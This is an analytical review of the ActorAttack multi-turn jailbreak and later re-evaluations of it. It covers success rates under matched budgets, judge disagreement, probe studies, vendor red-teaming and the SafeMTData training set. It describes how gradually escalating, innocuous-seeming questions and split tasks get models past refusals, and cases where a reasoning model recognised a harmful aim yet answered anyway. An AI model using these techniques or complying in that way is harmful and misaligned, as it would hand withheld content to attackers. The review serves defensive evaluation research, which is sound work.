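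Counting a request as broken when any variant succeeds is still a useful measure, as long as readers know it is being used. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it union coverage and recommends reporting it alongside the variation between settings. In one of its tests, the best of 36 variants of an attack succeeded on 81% of 100 HarmBench requests, while all 36 together covered every request. Typical variants did about five times worse than the best one. The combined figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether some route to the content exists, but it is a poor guide to what a single conversation is likely to achieve.

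The percentages from the experiment on actor types can't be compared directly with those from the main test. With three actors per request, the main test reached a success rate of 84.5% on GPT-4o, or 80.5% without adaptation. In the experiment on types, three creation actors reached 44%, nine actors of three types reached 68%, and all eighteen actors reached 80%. Eighteen actors covering every type should do at least as well as three ordinary ones, so this smaller experiment must have had harder requests, weaker actors or some other difference in its settings. The increase within it may still be real.

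### How different the questions were

Ren and colleagues also measured how varied the attack questions were, regardless of whether the attacks succeeded. They ran each multi-turn attack three times on every request and used a small language model, MiniLMv2, to turn each question into a list of numbers called an embedding. Questions with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

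The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs:

diversity = 1 − average of [φ(a) · φ(b) / (‖φ(a)‖ ‖φ(b)‖)]

Here φ(a) and φ(b) are the embeddings of two questions asked at the same turn, about the same target request, in different runs. Three runs give three pairs at each turn. For example, an attacker might open three conversations with the bakery's assistant by asking about the mill, the founder and the food inspector. If the similarities between these questions were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the average would be 0.6 and the diversity 0.4. If all three opening questions were about the history of rye bread, the diversity would be much closer to zero.

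On the four models in this test, ActorAttack scored 0.32 to 0.36, Crescendo 0.22 to 0.25, and Chain of Attack 0.16 to 0.21. Higher scores mean more variety, as defined in the appendix, although the table's caption calls the quantity a similarity. The order is the same on every model, which supports the claim that Crescendo's fixed examples lead its conversations towards the same openings.

The score is limited as a safety measure because it records only how far apart the questions are in meaning. An attack that drifted off topic could score well, and two very different questions might still exploit the same weakness. The score is best read as a check that the tree starts conversations in different places, as intended.

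These scores also can't be compared directly with those in other papers that use a similar formula. *HarmNet* reports diversity 15 to 25 points above ActorAttack's, but it compares whole conversations and includes only successful ones. Its printed formula also counts each pair once and then divides by the square of the number of conversations, so even identical conversations would score at least 0.5, which is higher than any score in the original test.

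The variety of ActorAttack's questions did not make them look more suspicious. Ren and colleagues ran them through Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. The questions scored much lower than the plain requests and lower than Crescendo's questions, in conversations with both GPT-4o and Claude. Chain of Attack's later questions scored lower still, but only because they had drifted away from the target, which made them of little use to an attacker.

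### How many messages the attack needed

To compare efficiency, Ren and colleagues counted the messages that each attack sent to the tested model, including retries. Running times would have been hard to compare because the attacks used different software. ActorAttack averaged 8.7 messages per request, 26% fewer than Crescendo's 11.8, while Chain of Attack averaged 20.4. ActorAttack's average is a little under two full conversations of five questions each.

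Chain of Attack's average is much higher because of Claude, on which it used 43.3 messages per request, compared with between 13.6 and 15.8 on each of the other models. ActorAttack and Crescendo also needed the most messages on Claude, 10.9 and 14.9 respectively.

Part of ActorAttack's advantage comes from its higher success rate, since an attack that stops when it succeeds sends fewer messages if it succeeds more often. The count also excludes the planning and drafting that the attacking model does before the conversation, so it is a fair guide to how much traffic a developer would see but a poor measure of the attacker's total computation.

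Crescendo sent more messages than ActorAttack did, so the main comparison can't be faulted for giving it too few. It is unknown whether Crescendo used those messages to start new conversations or to continue ones that were already going badly.

### The check against human annotators

All these success rates depend on GPT-4o's scores. To check them, Ren and colleagues had ten human annotators also assess the attack's results, then compared the overall success rate based on the annotators' assessments with the one based on GPT-4o's scores. This comparison would show whether GPT-4o was much too generous or much too strict.

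However, they did not report agreement case by case, and totals can be similar even when there is a lot of disagreement. Suppose a judge and a panel of people each mark 80 out of 100 replies as successful. They might have chosen the same 80, or their choices might overlap on only 60, in which case they would disagree about 40 replies. Two raters who each marked 80% of the replies as successful at random would agree more often, on about 68. Only a comparison of the individual verdicts could rule out this much disagreement.

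The individual verdicts matter because ActorAttack keeps going until the judge gives a 5, so every extra conversation is another chance for a mistaken 5. If a judge wrongly gave a 5 to one failed conversation in a hundred, and its mistakes were independent, then over three conversations it would count as successes about 3% of the requests that the target model had resisted every time. Over the eighteen conversations in the experiment with all six types, that figure would be about 17%.

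## Success rates under equal budgets and stricter judges

In the original experiments, ActorAttack beat Crescendo by 28 points on average, but the two attacks may not have had the same number of attempts. *MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, runs both attacks on the same requests, with the same attacking model and under stated limits, and then rechecks the successes with stricter judges. ActorAttack's success rate is far lower in these tests than in its own paper.

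### The matched test

The benchmark's developers used 159 of HarmBench's standard requests to compare five attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the two sizes of Llama 3. Besides ActorAttack, Crescendo and Chain of Attack, they included Foot-in-the-Door, which moves from harmless questions to more sensitive ones, and X-Teaming, in which several model agents plan and steer the conversation together. Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, wrote the questions for all five attacks, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

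Every attack ran under two budgets, both with at most five turns per conversation. The abundant budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the tested model per request. Under this budget, ActorAttack had five actors and moved on to the next whenever a conversation failed. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges and no restarts, so ActorAttack had only one actor.

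The developers also counted successes in two ways. One count used the attack's own judge, which for ActorAttack rates harmfulness on the five-point scale. The other required three judges to agree.

| Tested model | Abundant budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Abundant budget, three judges | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
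| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 59.8% | 23.9% | 37.1% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 18.9% |

On GPT-4o, ActorAttack succeeded on 103 of the 159 requests by the most lenient count and on 31 by the strictest. Of the five attacks compared with the limited budget and three judges, it ranked fourth on GPT-4o and GPT-5 and last on both Llama models. Crescendo did best on every model except GPT-5, where X-Teaming did best.

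### What the limited budget takes away

One objection to the limited budget is that it forbids fresh starts, while ActorAttack is designed to abandon an actor that leads nowhere and try another. The benchmark paper attributes ActorAttack's losses to this restriction.

The ban on restarts probably matters more than the cap of ten exchanges. Ren and colleagues needed an average of 8.7 messages per request, and Crescendo, which keeps working on a single conversation, succeeded almost as often with the smaller budget. On GPT-4o its success rate was 5 points higher (79.3% against 74.2%). A smaller budget shouldn't help an attack, so differences of about that size in these results may well be due to chance.

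X-Teaming is a better comparison because it also had to run without restarts, and with one strategy instead of ten. Its success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87.9% to 71.7%, a loss of less than a fifth, while ActorAttack lost more than half. On GPT-5 the losses were closer, at 44% for X-Teaming and 57% for ActorAttack. The ban on restarts therefore can't fully explain ActorAttack's decline. A single ActorAttack conversation was also much less likely to succeed than a single X-Teaming one.

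The limited results do give a rough idea of what one actor achieves. Fifty exchanges shared among five actors come to ten each, which is what the single actor had. If one actor succeeds on 30.8% of requests and five actors succeeded or failed independently, together they would reach

1 − (1 − 0.308)⁵ ≈ 84%

on GPT-4o, and about 56% on GPT-5. The observed rates were 64.8% and 35.2%. As in the original experiment on actor types, the extra actors helped a good deal but mostly succeeded on the same easier requests.

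So the limited figures are a poor measure of ActorAttack as its creators designed it. They are a reasonable measure of what an attacker gets from one conversation, which matters to a company that can notice and block an account after a failed attempt. For the method as a whole, the abundant budget is the fair test, and the objection doesn't apply to it. These are the success rates with that budget when all three judges had to agree:

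| Tested model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.8% | 19.0% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.1% | 64.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.6% | 52.8% | 59.5% |

Even with all five actors, ActorAttack trailed Crescendo by 21 to 28 points on three of the four models. Its 7-point lead on the fourth, GPT-5, is within the margin of error for 159 requests. Ren and colleagues reported the opposite ranking, and these results are the benchmark's strongest evidence against the claim that ActorAttack is the stronger attack.

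The reversal may depend partly on the attacking model. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4o to name the actors and predict the replies, and reported a success rate of 84.5% on GPT-4o with three actors. *MT-JailBench* used Qwen as the attacker and got 64.8% with five actors, scored on the same kind of scale. The request sets and software also differ, but Qwen may be worse at naming actors and predicting replies. *Fair ASR* (2026), which compares jailbreaks under a shared budget of calls to the tested model, repeats its model-driven attacks with a second attacking model and keeps everything else the same. *MT-JailBench* has no such check, so its ranking could change with a more knowledgeable attacker.

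Its developers also swapped components between attacks and found that the way an attack writes its questions accounts for most of the differences in success. They suggest that Crescendo and X-Teaming may do better because these attacks, unlike ActorAttack, write each question after seeing the latest reply. That would fit the drop Ren and colleagues saw when they switched off adaptation altogether.

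### When three judges have to agree

ActorAttack, Crescendo and X-Teaming all use the five-point scale, so their losses under the stricter count are directly comparable. On GPT-4o with the abundant budget, at least one other judge rejected 33% of ActorAttack's successes, 17% of X-Teaming's and 13% of Crescendo's. The two additional judges come from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door and give yes-or-no verdicts. Those two attacks lost the most, and Foot-in-the-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6%. Chain of Attack's judge counted less than half as many Foot-in-the-Door successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did, which is a good reason not to rely only on a judge supplied by an attack's creators.

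One plausible reason ActorAttack's successes are more disputed than Crescendo's is that its conversations start on a topic related to the target and sometimes never reach the target itself. Suppose a conversation about the mill ends with the bakery's assistant explaining in detail how local bakers make rye bread from that flour. One judge might give the top score because the recipe is complete, while another might object that it isn't the recipe the attacker wanted. This explanation is a guess, because *MT-JailBench* doesn't break down the disputed replies.

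The stricter count may not be more accurate. All three judges are GPT-4o with different instructions, so they may make the same mistakes. Requiring them to agree also discards real successes. If the two additional judges each wrongly rejected one real success in ten, independently of each other, the count would miss 19% of real successes even if the first judge made no mistakes. Crescendo's count fell by only 13% under the same judges, so they probably don't make errors at that rate in general, though ActorAttack's replies may be harder to judge. No human reviewers settled the disagreements.

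The judges could also miss successes because they score one reply at a time. *JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreaks, notes that the multi-turn studies it surveyed generally assess the model's final reply. If the bakery's assistant names the flour in its second reply, the proving time in its third and the oven temperature in its fourth, the customer has the recipe even though no single reply contains it.

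If mistaken top scores accumulate over many conversations, the other judges should reject a larger share of successes under the abundant budget than under the limited one. They did so on both Llama models, rejecting 38% under the abundant budget and 26% under the limited one for the 70B model, and 43% and 25% for the 8B model. On GPT-4o and GPT-5, they rejected a slightly smaller share under the abundant budget. Over all four models, they rejected 36% and 30%, which is weak evidence at best that mistaken scores accumulate.

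Judges can make a far bigger difference than this. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that put harmful requests into languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases of refusal, and 2.7% when a model judged the replies with the instructions from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. The replies that didn't refuse were apparently almost never useful. ActorAttack's fall from 64.8% to 43.4% is moderate by comparison, and a substantial share of its successes holds up. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

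### More actors, and drafting with predicted replies

In their August 2026 survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues tested which components of ActorAttack matter. They used 400 HarmBench requests and three models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the questions and GPT-4o judged the replies. They counted a score of 4 or higher as a success, so their rates would be higher than under the original rule, which accepts only a 5.

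In one experiment, Li and colleagues raised the number of actors from one to five. The success rate rose on all three models, but by smaller and smaller amounts. They conclude that additional actors mainly raise the chance of finding one conversation that works. This claim is more modest than the one Ren and colleagues made for their six types, and the evidence fits it better. Li and colleagues also write that the different routes expose complementary weaknesses, but the experiment can't establish this because each added actor is also another attempt.

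An experiment in *MT-JailBench* tests this more directly, although with other attacks. It compares X-Teaming's question writing, which follows a different prepared strategy on each run, with Crescendo's, which repeats one strategy and varies only through randomness. Over 15 runs, the two succeeded on a similar number of requests, but Crescendo got there sooner. On Llama 3 70B, X-Teaming's opening questions varied slightly more from run to run than Crescendo's (average similarity 0.76 against 0.78), but over whole conversations both had a similarity of 0.78. Conversations that open differently may become similar because they all pursue the same goal.

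If that also holds for ActorAttack, its tree of actors may add little beyond the effect of repeated attempts. However, Crescendo's advantage in writing questions could hide a real benefit from variety.

In the survey's other experiment, Li and colleagues kept three actors and, according to their appendix, switched off only self-talk, the drafting of questions against predicted replies. Success fell substantially on all three models, which is good evidence that this drafting matters. The experiment doesn't show what would happen without any planned order of topics, although the survey's description of the removed component, the "reasoning chains" that lead from an innocent subject to the target, sounds like the whole question chain.

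Li and colleagues also conclude that this component contributes more than the variety of actors. However, the two experiments aren't on the same scale, because one removes the component completely while the other varies the number of actors from one to five and never tests zero. Which looks more important therefore depends partly on the range of actor counts tested.

### Deliberate order or mere length

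Planned conversations are usually longer, and length alone might make a model less likely to refuse. Li and colleagues tried to separate the effects of planning and length using two attacks other than ActorAttack.

The first test compared three ways of pursuing 100 harmful requests: asking once, repeating the refused request up to ten times in slightly different words, and using Foot-in-the-Door for up to ten turns. Repeating the request worked only slightly more often than asking once. On GPT-4o the three success rates were 12%, 18% and 71%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the most resistant of the four models, they were 5%, 9% and 44%.

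But repeating the request isn't a neutral control for length, because it fills the conversation with the model's own refusals, and a model that has just refused several times may be more likely to refuse again. The test shows that a planned approach works better than repeating the request, but it doesn't establish the stronger conclusion that order matters and length doesn't.

The second test has better controls. It used MRCJ, an attack that puts a series of preliminary questions, each labelled by how harmful it is, before the final one. Li and colleagues compared three arrangements with the same number of turns: steadily increasing harmfulness, mild questions throughout, and a random order. Each rate below is based on 50 final questions.

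| Tested model | Increasing | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The increasing order does at least as well as the other arrangements on all seven models, but it ties with one of them on three models, and several of its leads are two to four requests. The evidence is clearest on Llama 3, where the increasing order has 41 successes and the other two arrangements have 23 and 24. The average success rates are 89% for the increasing order, 77% for mild questions and 60% for the random order.

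Length therefore doesn't fully explain the advantage, at least for these small and fairly old models. Li and colleagues conclude only that the advantage is "consistent with a contribution from intent organization beyond accumulated context volume". The high rates for mild questions also suggest that innocuous earlier turns can account for much of an attack's success without any escalation. The comparison can't show how much, because it doesn't include a condition with the final question alone. ActorAttack hasn't had a test of this kind, but these results make it likely that its planned order contributes something, though they don't show how much.

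### GPT-5 and later models

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model with a known ActorAttack result. ActorAttack's success rate on GPT-5 was between 49% and 59% of its rate on GPT-4o in all four combinations of budget and judge, so GPT-5 was about twice as resistant however success was measured. Under the strictest combination, the attack succeeded on 17 requests, or 10.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 17%. The benchmark's developers caution that results for closed models may reflect the company's filters as well as the model's own behaviour.

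Nobody appears to have published ActorAttack results for late-2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Researchers still use the attack as a baseline, but often on older models. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (October 2026), for example, compares it with other multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two Llama 3 models.

Results from other attacks are not a safe guide to the missing ones, because two attacks' success rates on the same model can differ about tenfold. *MT-JailBench* also ran Crescendo and X-Teaming on a wider range of models, using only the five-point judge. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of requests and X-Teaming on 3.1%. The rates were 62.9% and 40.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. X-Teaming did better against GPT-5, with 32.7% to Crescendo's 25.2%.

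### Developers' own multi-turn tests

The companies that make the leading models also test for harm that develops over a conversation, using their own attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers, derived from internal red-teaming, that read the model's answers and change their approach over several turns. If an attacker has n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is equivalent to counting a request as broken when any attempt succeeds, except that it scores the model's success instead of the attacker's.

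OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its earlier models and regards this as promising evidence that the robustness generalises, because these attackers differed considerably from those it had used in training. The test ran without the additional safeguards that protect the public product. OpenAI doesn't report a score for ActorAttack in this test, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the attackers are internal.

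Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses a different test. Policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model plays that user, steering the conversation gradually towards a harmful outcome. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. In a new set of 160 conversations about influence operations, even partial help counts against the model, whereas ActorAttack's scoring treats partial help as a failed attack.

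Without a system prompt, the new model scored about as well overall as its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5, but worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. The system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site reduced these gaps. Anthropic had similarly described Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with Opus 4.8's. Expert reviewers of the newer model's transcripts found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. Both weaknesses bear on attacks like ActorAttack, but the reviewers did not find either to be pervasive.

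Anthropic also had outside testers attack Fable 5.1 with its cybersecurity safeguards in place. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan tried to obtain information through chat on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on two, both dual-use. Human red teamers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on a different set of tasks and reported 11 possible breaches. In ten of these, they had split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never revealed the objective. When they stated the objective, the safeguards blocked the request.

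These ten cases resemble ActorAttack's premise more closely than anything else in the two companies' tests, though they did limited harm. Six produced no working exploit, and the other four needed a second, less capable model to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could get similar results without Fable's help, but it reports no test of this.

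## Why safety training misses ordinary questions about related subjects

Ren and colleagues explain ActorAttack's success by a mismatch between two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text how harmful subjects relate to neutral ones. Developers then train it to refuse, mostly with examples that ask for something harmful outright. A question about a related subject doesn't resemble those examples, so the model answers it, and a series of such answers can add up to the content it was supposed to withhold.

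Much of this is probably right, but it leaves open whether the model fails to detect where the conversation is heading or detects it and answers anyway. Better detection alone would help only in the first case.

### Natural and malicious distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data that developers trained a model on and the data it receives later. A program that learned to recognise loaves from photographs taken in daylight may fail on ones taken at dusk. Refusals can fail in the same way when a request differs from those in the safety training.

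Ren and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a *malicious* shift, the attacker keeps the harmful request but puts it in a form that hardly anyone would use in good faith, such as a cipher or computer code. For example, a customer might send the bakery's assistant a coded demand for the rye loaf recipe. In a *natural* shift, the attacker asks ordinary-looking questions about related subjects, such as which kinds of rye the mill grinds.

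The distinction matters because a developer can often recognise a malicious shift by its odd form, while ordinary questions give no such warning.

But the boundary between the two is blurry. The first version of the paper groups languages with little training data together with ciphers and code. Millions of people write Zulu every day, though messages in it may be rare in a model's safety training.

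### Stated and implied requests

The claim about pre-training is the easiest to accept, because the attacking model fills in the actor network from what it learned in training, and the tested models can give detailed answers about the same actors.

The claim about safety training fits the public refusal datasets, which contain mostly single, explicit requests. For closed models it is an inference, because the companies don't publish their full training data. It may also be less true of recent models, since OpenAI used automated attackers when it trained GPT-6 Astra.

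Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether refusals depend on an explicit request, in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They gave 15 models the same 100 harmful requests in several forms. In the control, the request appeared word for word in the material the model had to read. In the other versions, they split it into fragments, none of which stated the whole aim. Every version ended with the same neutral question, which only asked the model to bring the material together.

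The table gives the average share of safe outcomes, where "safe" means that the judge did not give the top harmfulness score.

| Form of the request | No added context | 64,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 95% |
| Two fragments to combine | 60% | 45% |
| Three fragments to follow in order | 54% | 41% |
| Four fragments with a missing link to infer | 52% | 40% |

With four fragments and no added context, GPT-5.2 was safe in 92% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 28%. Failure to understand the fragments doesn't explain the drop in safety, because a model must work out a harmful aim before it can fulfil it. The models also reconstructed harmless aims accurately when Fu and colleagues split them in the same way.

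This is strong evidence that refusals depend heavily on whether someone states the harmful aim, but weaker evidence about ActorAttack. Fu and colleagues put everything into one input, and their fragments are pieces of the harmful request, whereas many of ActorAttack's questions are about other subjects.

### Ordinary questions in an unusual order

Calling the shift "natural" is more questionable for a whole conversation. Each of ActorAttack's questions may be ordinary, but the attacker chooses them all with the target request in mind. A curious customer who asks about the mill might next ask about windmills, opening hours or the miller's family, while the attacker's next question brings the conversation closer to the recipe.

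A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each question in a conversation is twice as likely to come from somebody after the recipe as from an ordinary customer who has asked the same things so far. A single question then tells the bakery very little. Over five questions, the ratios multiply:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

A recipe thief is 32 times as likely as an innocent customer to ask the whole series of questions, so the series is much less natural than any single question in it. But if only one customer in 10,000 is a thief, the chance that this customer is one is still only about 1 in 300. An assistant that refused at this point would almost always be refusing an innocent person.

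In their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues use the term *observation scope* for how much a safeguard can examine: one message, one conversation or several linked conversations. They place ActorAttack's way of building context among the methods whose purpose becomes visible at the conversation level. In their tests of other attacks, a planned order often worked better than a random one, which suggests that the order itself has an effect.

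Ren and colleagues did not compare their conversations with real ones. Llama Guard 2's low ratings for the questions don't show that they are natural, because a question can look safe even if people rarely ask it. Comparing single questions and whole sequences with logs of ordinary conversations would measure naturalness more directly.

The adaptation step fits the description least well, because rewording a refused question to get past the refusal is closer to a malicious shift. But the attack kept most of its success without this step, so natural-looking questions could still account for most of the results.

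### Why the same questions work on several models

The success of questions written in advance on several companies' models fits Ren and colleagues' explanation, since similar training should leave similar gaps.

This explanation predicts that attacks will transfer between models, but transfer is only weak evidence for it because other explanations predict the same result. Developers train all these models to be helpful, which includes answering ordinary questions about a mill. Some of the questions may be ones that any sensible policy would allow, in which case the models answer because developers chose to permit the subject, not because of a gap in safety training. The models also share a great deal of general knowledge, so a question that gets a detailed answer from one will probably get one from another.

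Models don't share all their weaknesses either. In a further test of MRCJ's graded questions, Li and colleagues varied how quickly the harmfulness rose while keeping the end point and the number of steps the same. Across seven schedules, the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama 3, but only from 86% to 100% on Vicuna 7B, an older and weaker model. A common gap in training can't fully explain the weakness if pacing matters much more for one model than for another.

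### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also examine how a model processes these conversations internally. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called a representation. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to detect from these numbers whether a text is harmful.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft used probes to study Crescendo on Llama 3 8B and on a version with circuit breaking. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded in 64.2% of runs against the original model and 54.2% against the version with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking had cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, so very little of that protection carried over to Crescendo.

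Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on single exchanges, and the probes correctly classified more than 99% of new single-turn examples. They then took the final harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and had the model process it after different amounts of the earlier conversation. As they included more turns, the probes generally classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, even though the reply itself was unchanged. Replacing the conversation with the blunt request raised that share again.

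*GRAF (2025)*, which presents another multi-turn attack, reports a similar pattern on HarmBench. Its attack moved the representations of harmful requests closer to those of matched harmless ones, and a longer conversation history moved them slightly closer still.

These results fit the idea that safety training does not cover such conversations. However, the five Crescendo conversations were made by hand and all succeeded, so there were no failures to compare them with. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that a probe may respond not to harmfulness but to some other difference between single exchanges and conversations.

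A later study that includes ActorAttack seems at first to contradict them. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, ran ActorAttack, Crescendo and X-Teaming against three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took representations from the end of the user's message, not from the reply, and calculated a "harmfulness direction":

v = average representation of harmful cases − average representation of harmless cases

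A new message gets a high score if its representation points along v. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

Separation improved as the conversations went on, most clearly for ActorAttack and Crescendo. It was best when the model had the full history and generally worse when it had only the latest message. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks do not work by hiding harmfulness from the model.

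They suggest that part of the improvement may come from later questions being more explicit. If so, the last questions in an attack are less ordinary than the first. They describe ActorAttack's actors as "fictional", but the original method looks for real people and things, so their version of the attack may have differed.

The two studies can be reconciled. Bullwinkel and colleagues looked for signs of harm with a probe trained on single exchanges, while the direction that worked best for Husieva and Alvarez came from multi-turn conversations. A multi-turn conversation may therefore leave clear signs of harm inside the model, but in a form that training on single requests never connected with refusal.

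Another result supports this reading. Husieva and Alvarez calculated a second direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal. It aligned only weakly with the harmfulness direction. They follow Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

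If this is right, Ren and colleagues' explanation needs a small but important change. The model may have the information it needs to recognise the harm but not connect that information to a refusal. The evidence so far is correlational, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers could test the idea by changing the representations directly and checking whether the model then refuses.

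### When the model recognises the purpose and answers anyway

Ren and colleagues report that o1-preview, a reasoning model, sometimes identified the harmful purpose of an ActorAttack conversation and refused. In other cases, its written reasoning identified the purpose and the need to follow its safety policy, but it still gave the harmful answer. They see this as a possible conflict between the goals of helpfulness and safety.

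The second observation is based on two conversations in the 2024 version of the paper and one in the 2025 version. Ren and colleagues don't report how often the reasoning identified the purpose in the attack's other successes, so the examples show that the failure can happen, but not that it is common. OpenAI also hid o1-preview's raw reasoning and showed users a model-written summary, so the published text is at best an indirect record of that reasoning.

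Later evidence suggests it does happen in other models. Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026), in *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, tested three small open reasoning models in 450 conversations of 15 turns each. The attacker, another small model, asked for restricted technical knowledge and tried to persuade the tested model that nobody was watching. Three other models judged the reasoning and the reply separately.

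Safe reasoning led to an unsafe reply in 2.4% to 13.8% of turns, depending on the model and its instructions. The published counts total 1,664 unsafe replies. Only 481 of these (29%) followed reasoning that the judges had labelled safe, so most unsafe replies came after reasoning that was already unsafe.

These figures are rough. The judges labeled the reasoning and the reply differently in 43% of all turns, usually because unsafe reasoning came before a safe reply, and some of these differences may be judging errors. A model could also repeat the same unsafe reply over many turns, so the 481 turns may come from far fewer conversations. Kasu and colleagues tested only one type of harm, and their attacker was much blunter than ActorAttack.

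Other experiments indicate that reasoning does help, particularly when developers train it for this purpose. Fu and colleagues found that models refused more of the implied requests when they reasoned for longer. The reasoning texts suggest that part of the gain came from recognising harmful intent more often. The models still gave some unsafe replies, and every answer required more computation.

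*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models (2026)* describes training that changes a model's reasoning steps. Under Crescendo, the share of harmful replies was 52.5% for the original models, based on DeepSeek's R1, and 15% after this training. With two other safety training methods for reasoning models, the share was 32.5% and 22.5%. The retrained model tended to refuse mid-conversation, when the subject began to turn harmful. All four rates are multiples of 2.5 points, which would fit a test with only 40 cases, so the ranking of the three training methods is uncertain. Even with so few cases, the fall from 52.5% to 15% is too large to dismiss as chance.

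*TRACE*, a defence that has the model reason explicitly about where the dialogue is going, had the lowest attack success rate on six of the seven multi-turn attacks in its tests. This kind of reasoning can make a model considerably safer, though thinking before answering is evidently not enough by itself.

### Whether a top score means real help

All of this assumes that the attack obtains information worth withholding. A judge's score of 5 doesn't measure whether instructions would work, whether the facts are correct or whether the reader could have found them elsewhere. Ren and colleagues had human annotators check the harmfulness ratings, but that didn't test practical use either.

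Bullwinkel and colleagues had trouble even judging whether a reply fulfilled the request. Their automated scorers' results did not always match the team's definition of success, so they carried out the five main attacks by hand. They add that neither official policy nor subject experts informed their criteria.

For information, the relevant quantity is the *uplift*, the difference that the model makes to someone who already has other sources:

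uplift = chance of success with the model and other sources − chance of success with the other sources alone

An attacker may sometimes gain little new information from ActorAttack. The attack relies on actors that a language model already knows about, usually because people have written about them publicly. Similarly, if a bakery's founder once gave a newspaper the full recipe, a customer who gets it from the bakery's assistant gains very little.

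Public information can still be dangerous when a model assembles it. A customer who wanted to copy a baker's bread might find the type of flour in one interview, the proving time in another and the oven temperature in an old television programme. An assistant that combined these details, corrected the mistakes and answered follow-up questions would save the customer a lot of work. On a dangerous subject, the same help could matter far more to someone who lacked the skill to do that work alone.

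Uplift is also a poor measure for requests where the text itself is harmful, such as harassment or propaganda. Nobody needs secret knowledge to write a hateful essay, but a model can produce a fluent one in seconds, then a thousand variations. For these requests, the measure should be whether someone could use the reply as it stands.

Some of Ren and colleagues' published examples are doubtful by that standard. In two of them, the target request was for a text in favour of discrimination, but the conversations ended with replies that described arguments for past discriminatory policies and attributed them to the policies' supporters. A propagandist could adapt this material, but a history textbook might contain much the same. The examples are shortened, so the full replies may have gone further.

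Trying to use the output would give stronger evidence of harm. Anthropic's account of the outside cybersecurity tests on Claude Fable 5.1 provides some of this evidence by recording how many breaches produced no working exploit. For other subjects, experts could check the replies for accuracy, and a controlled trial could compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. ActorAttack's success rates measure how often a model breaks its developers' rules, and they would be the same whether the replies were dangerous or freely available in a library.

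## How SafeMTData was built and what it contains

Models may answer ActorAttack's questions partly because their refusal training consists of blunt, single requests. Ren and colleagues built SafeMTData to train models on conversations as well. They ran their own attack on a model, kept the conversations that succeeded, and put a refusal where each one first turned harmful.

### From a harmful request to a training example

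The process began with 600 harmful instructions sampled from the circuit-breaking training set. That set leaves out requests that overlap with HarmBench, which supplies the test requests. Without this filter, a model might refuse a test request only because it had been trained on it.

The filter removes requests shared between the training data and the tests, but the training conversations and one of the tests both use ActorAttack. A model could therefore learn to recognise the usual course of an ActorAttack conversation without getting better at resisting other attacks.

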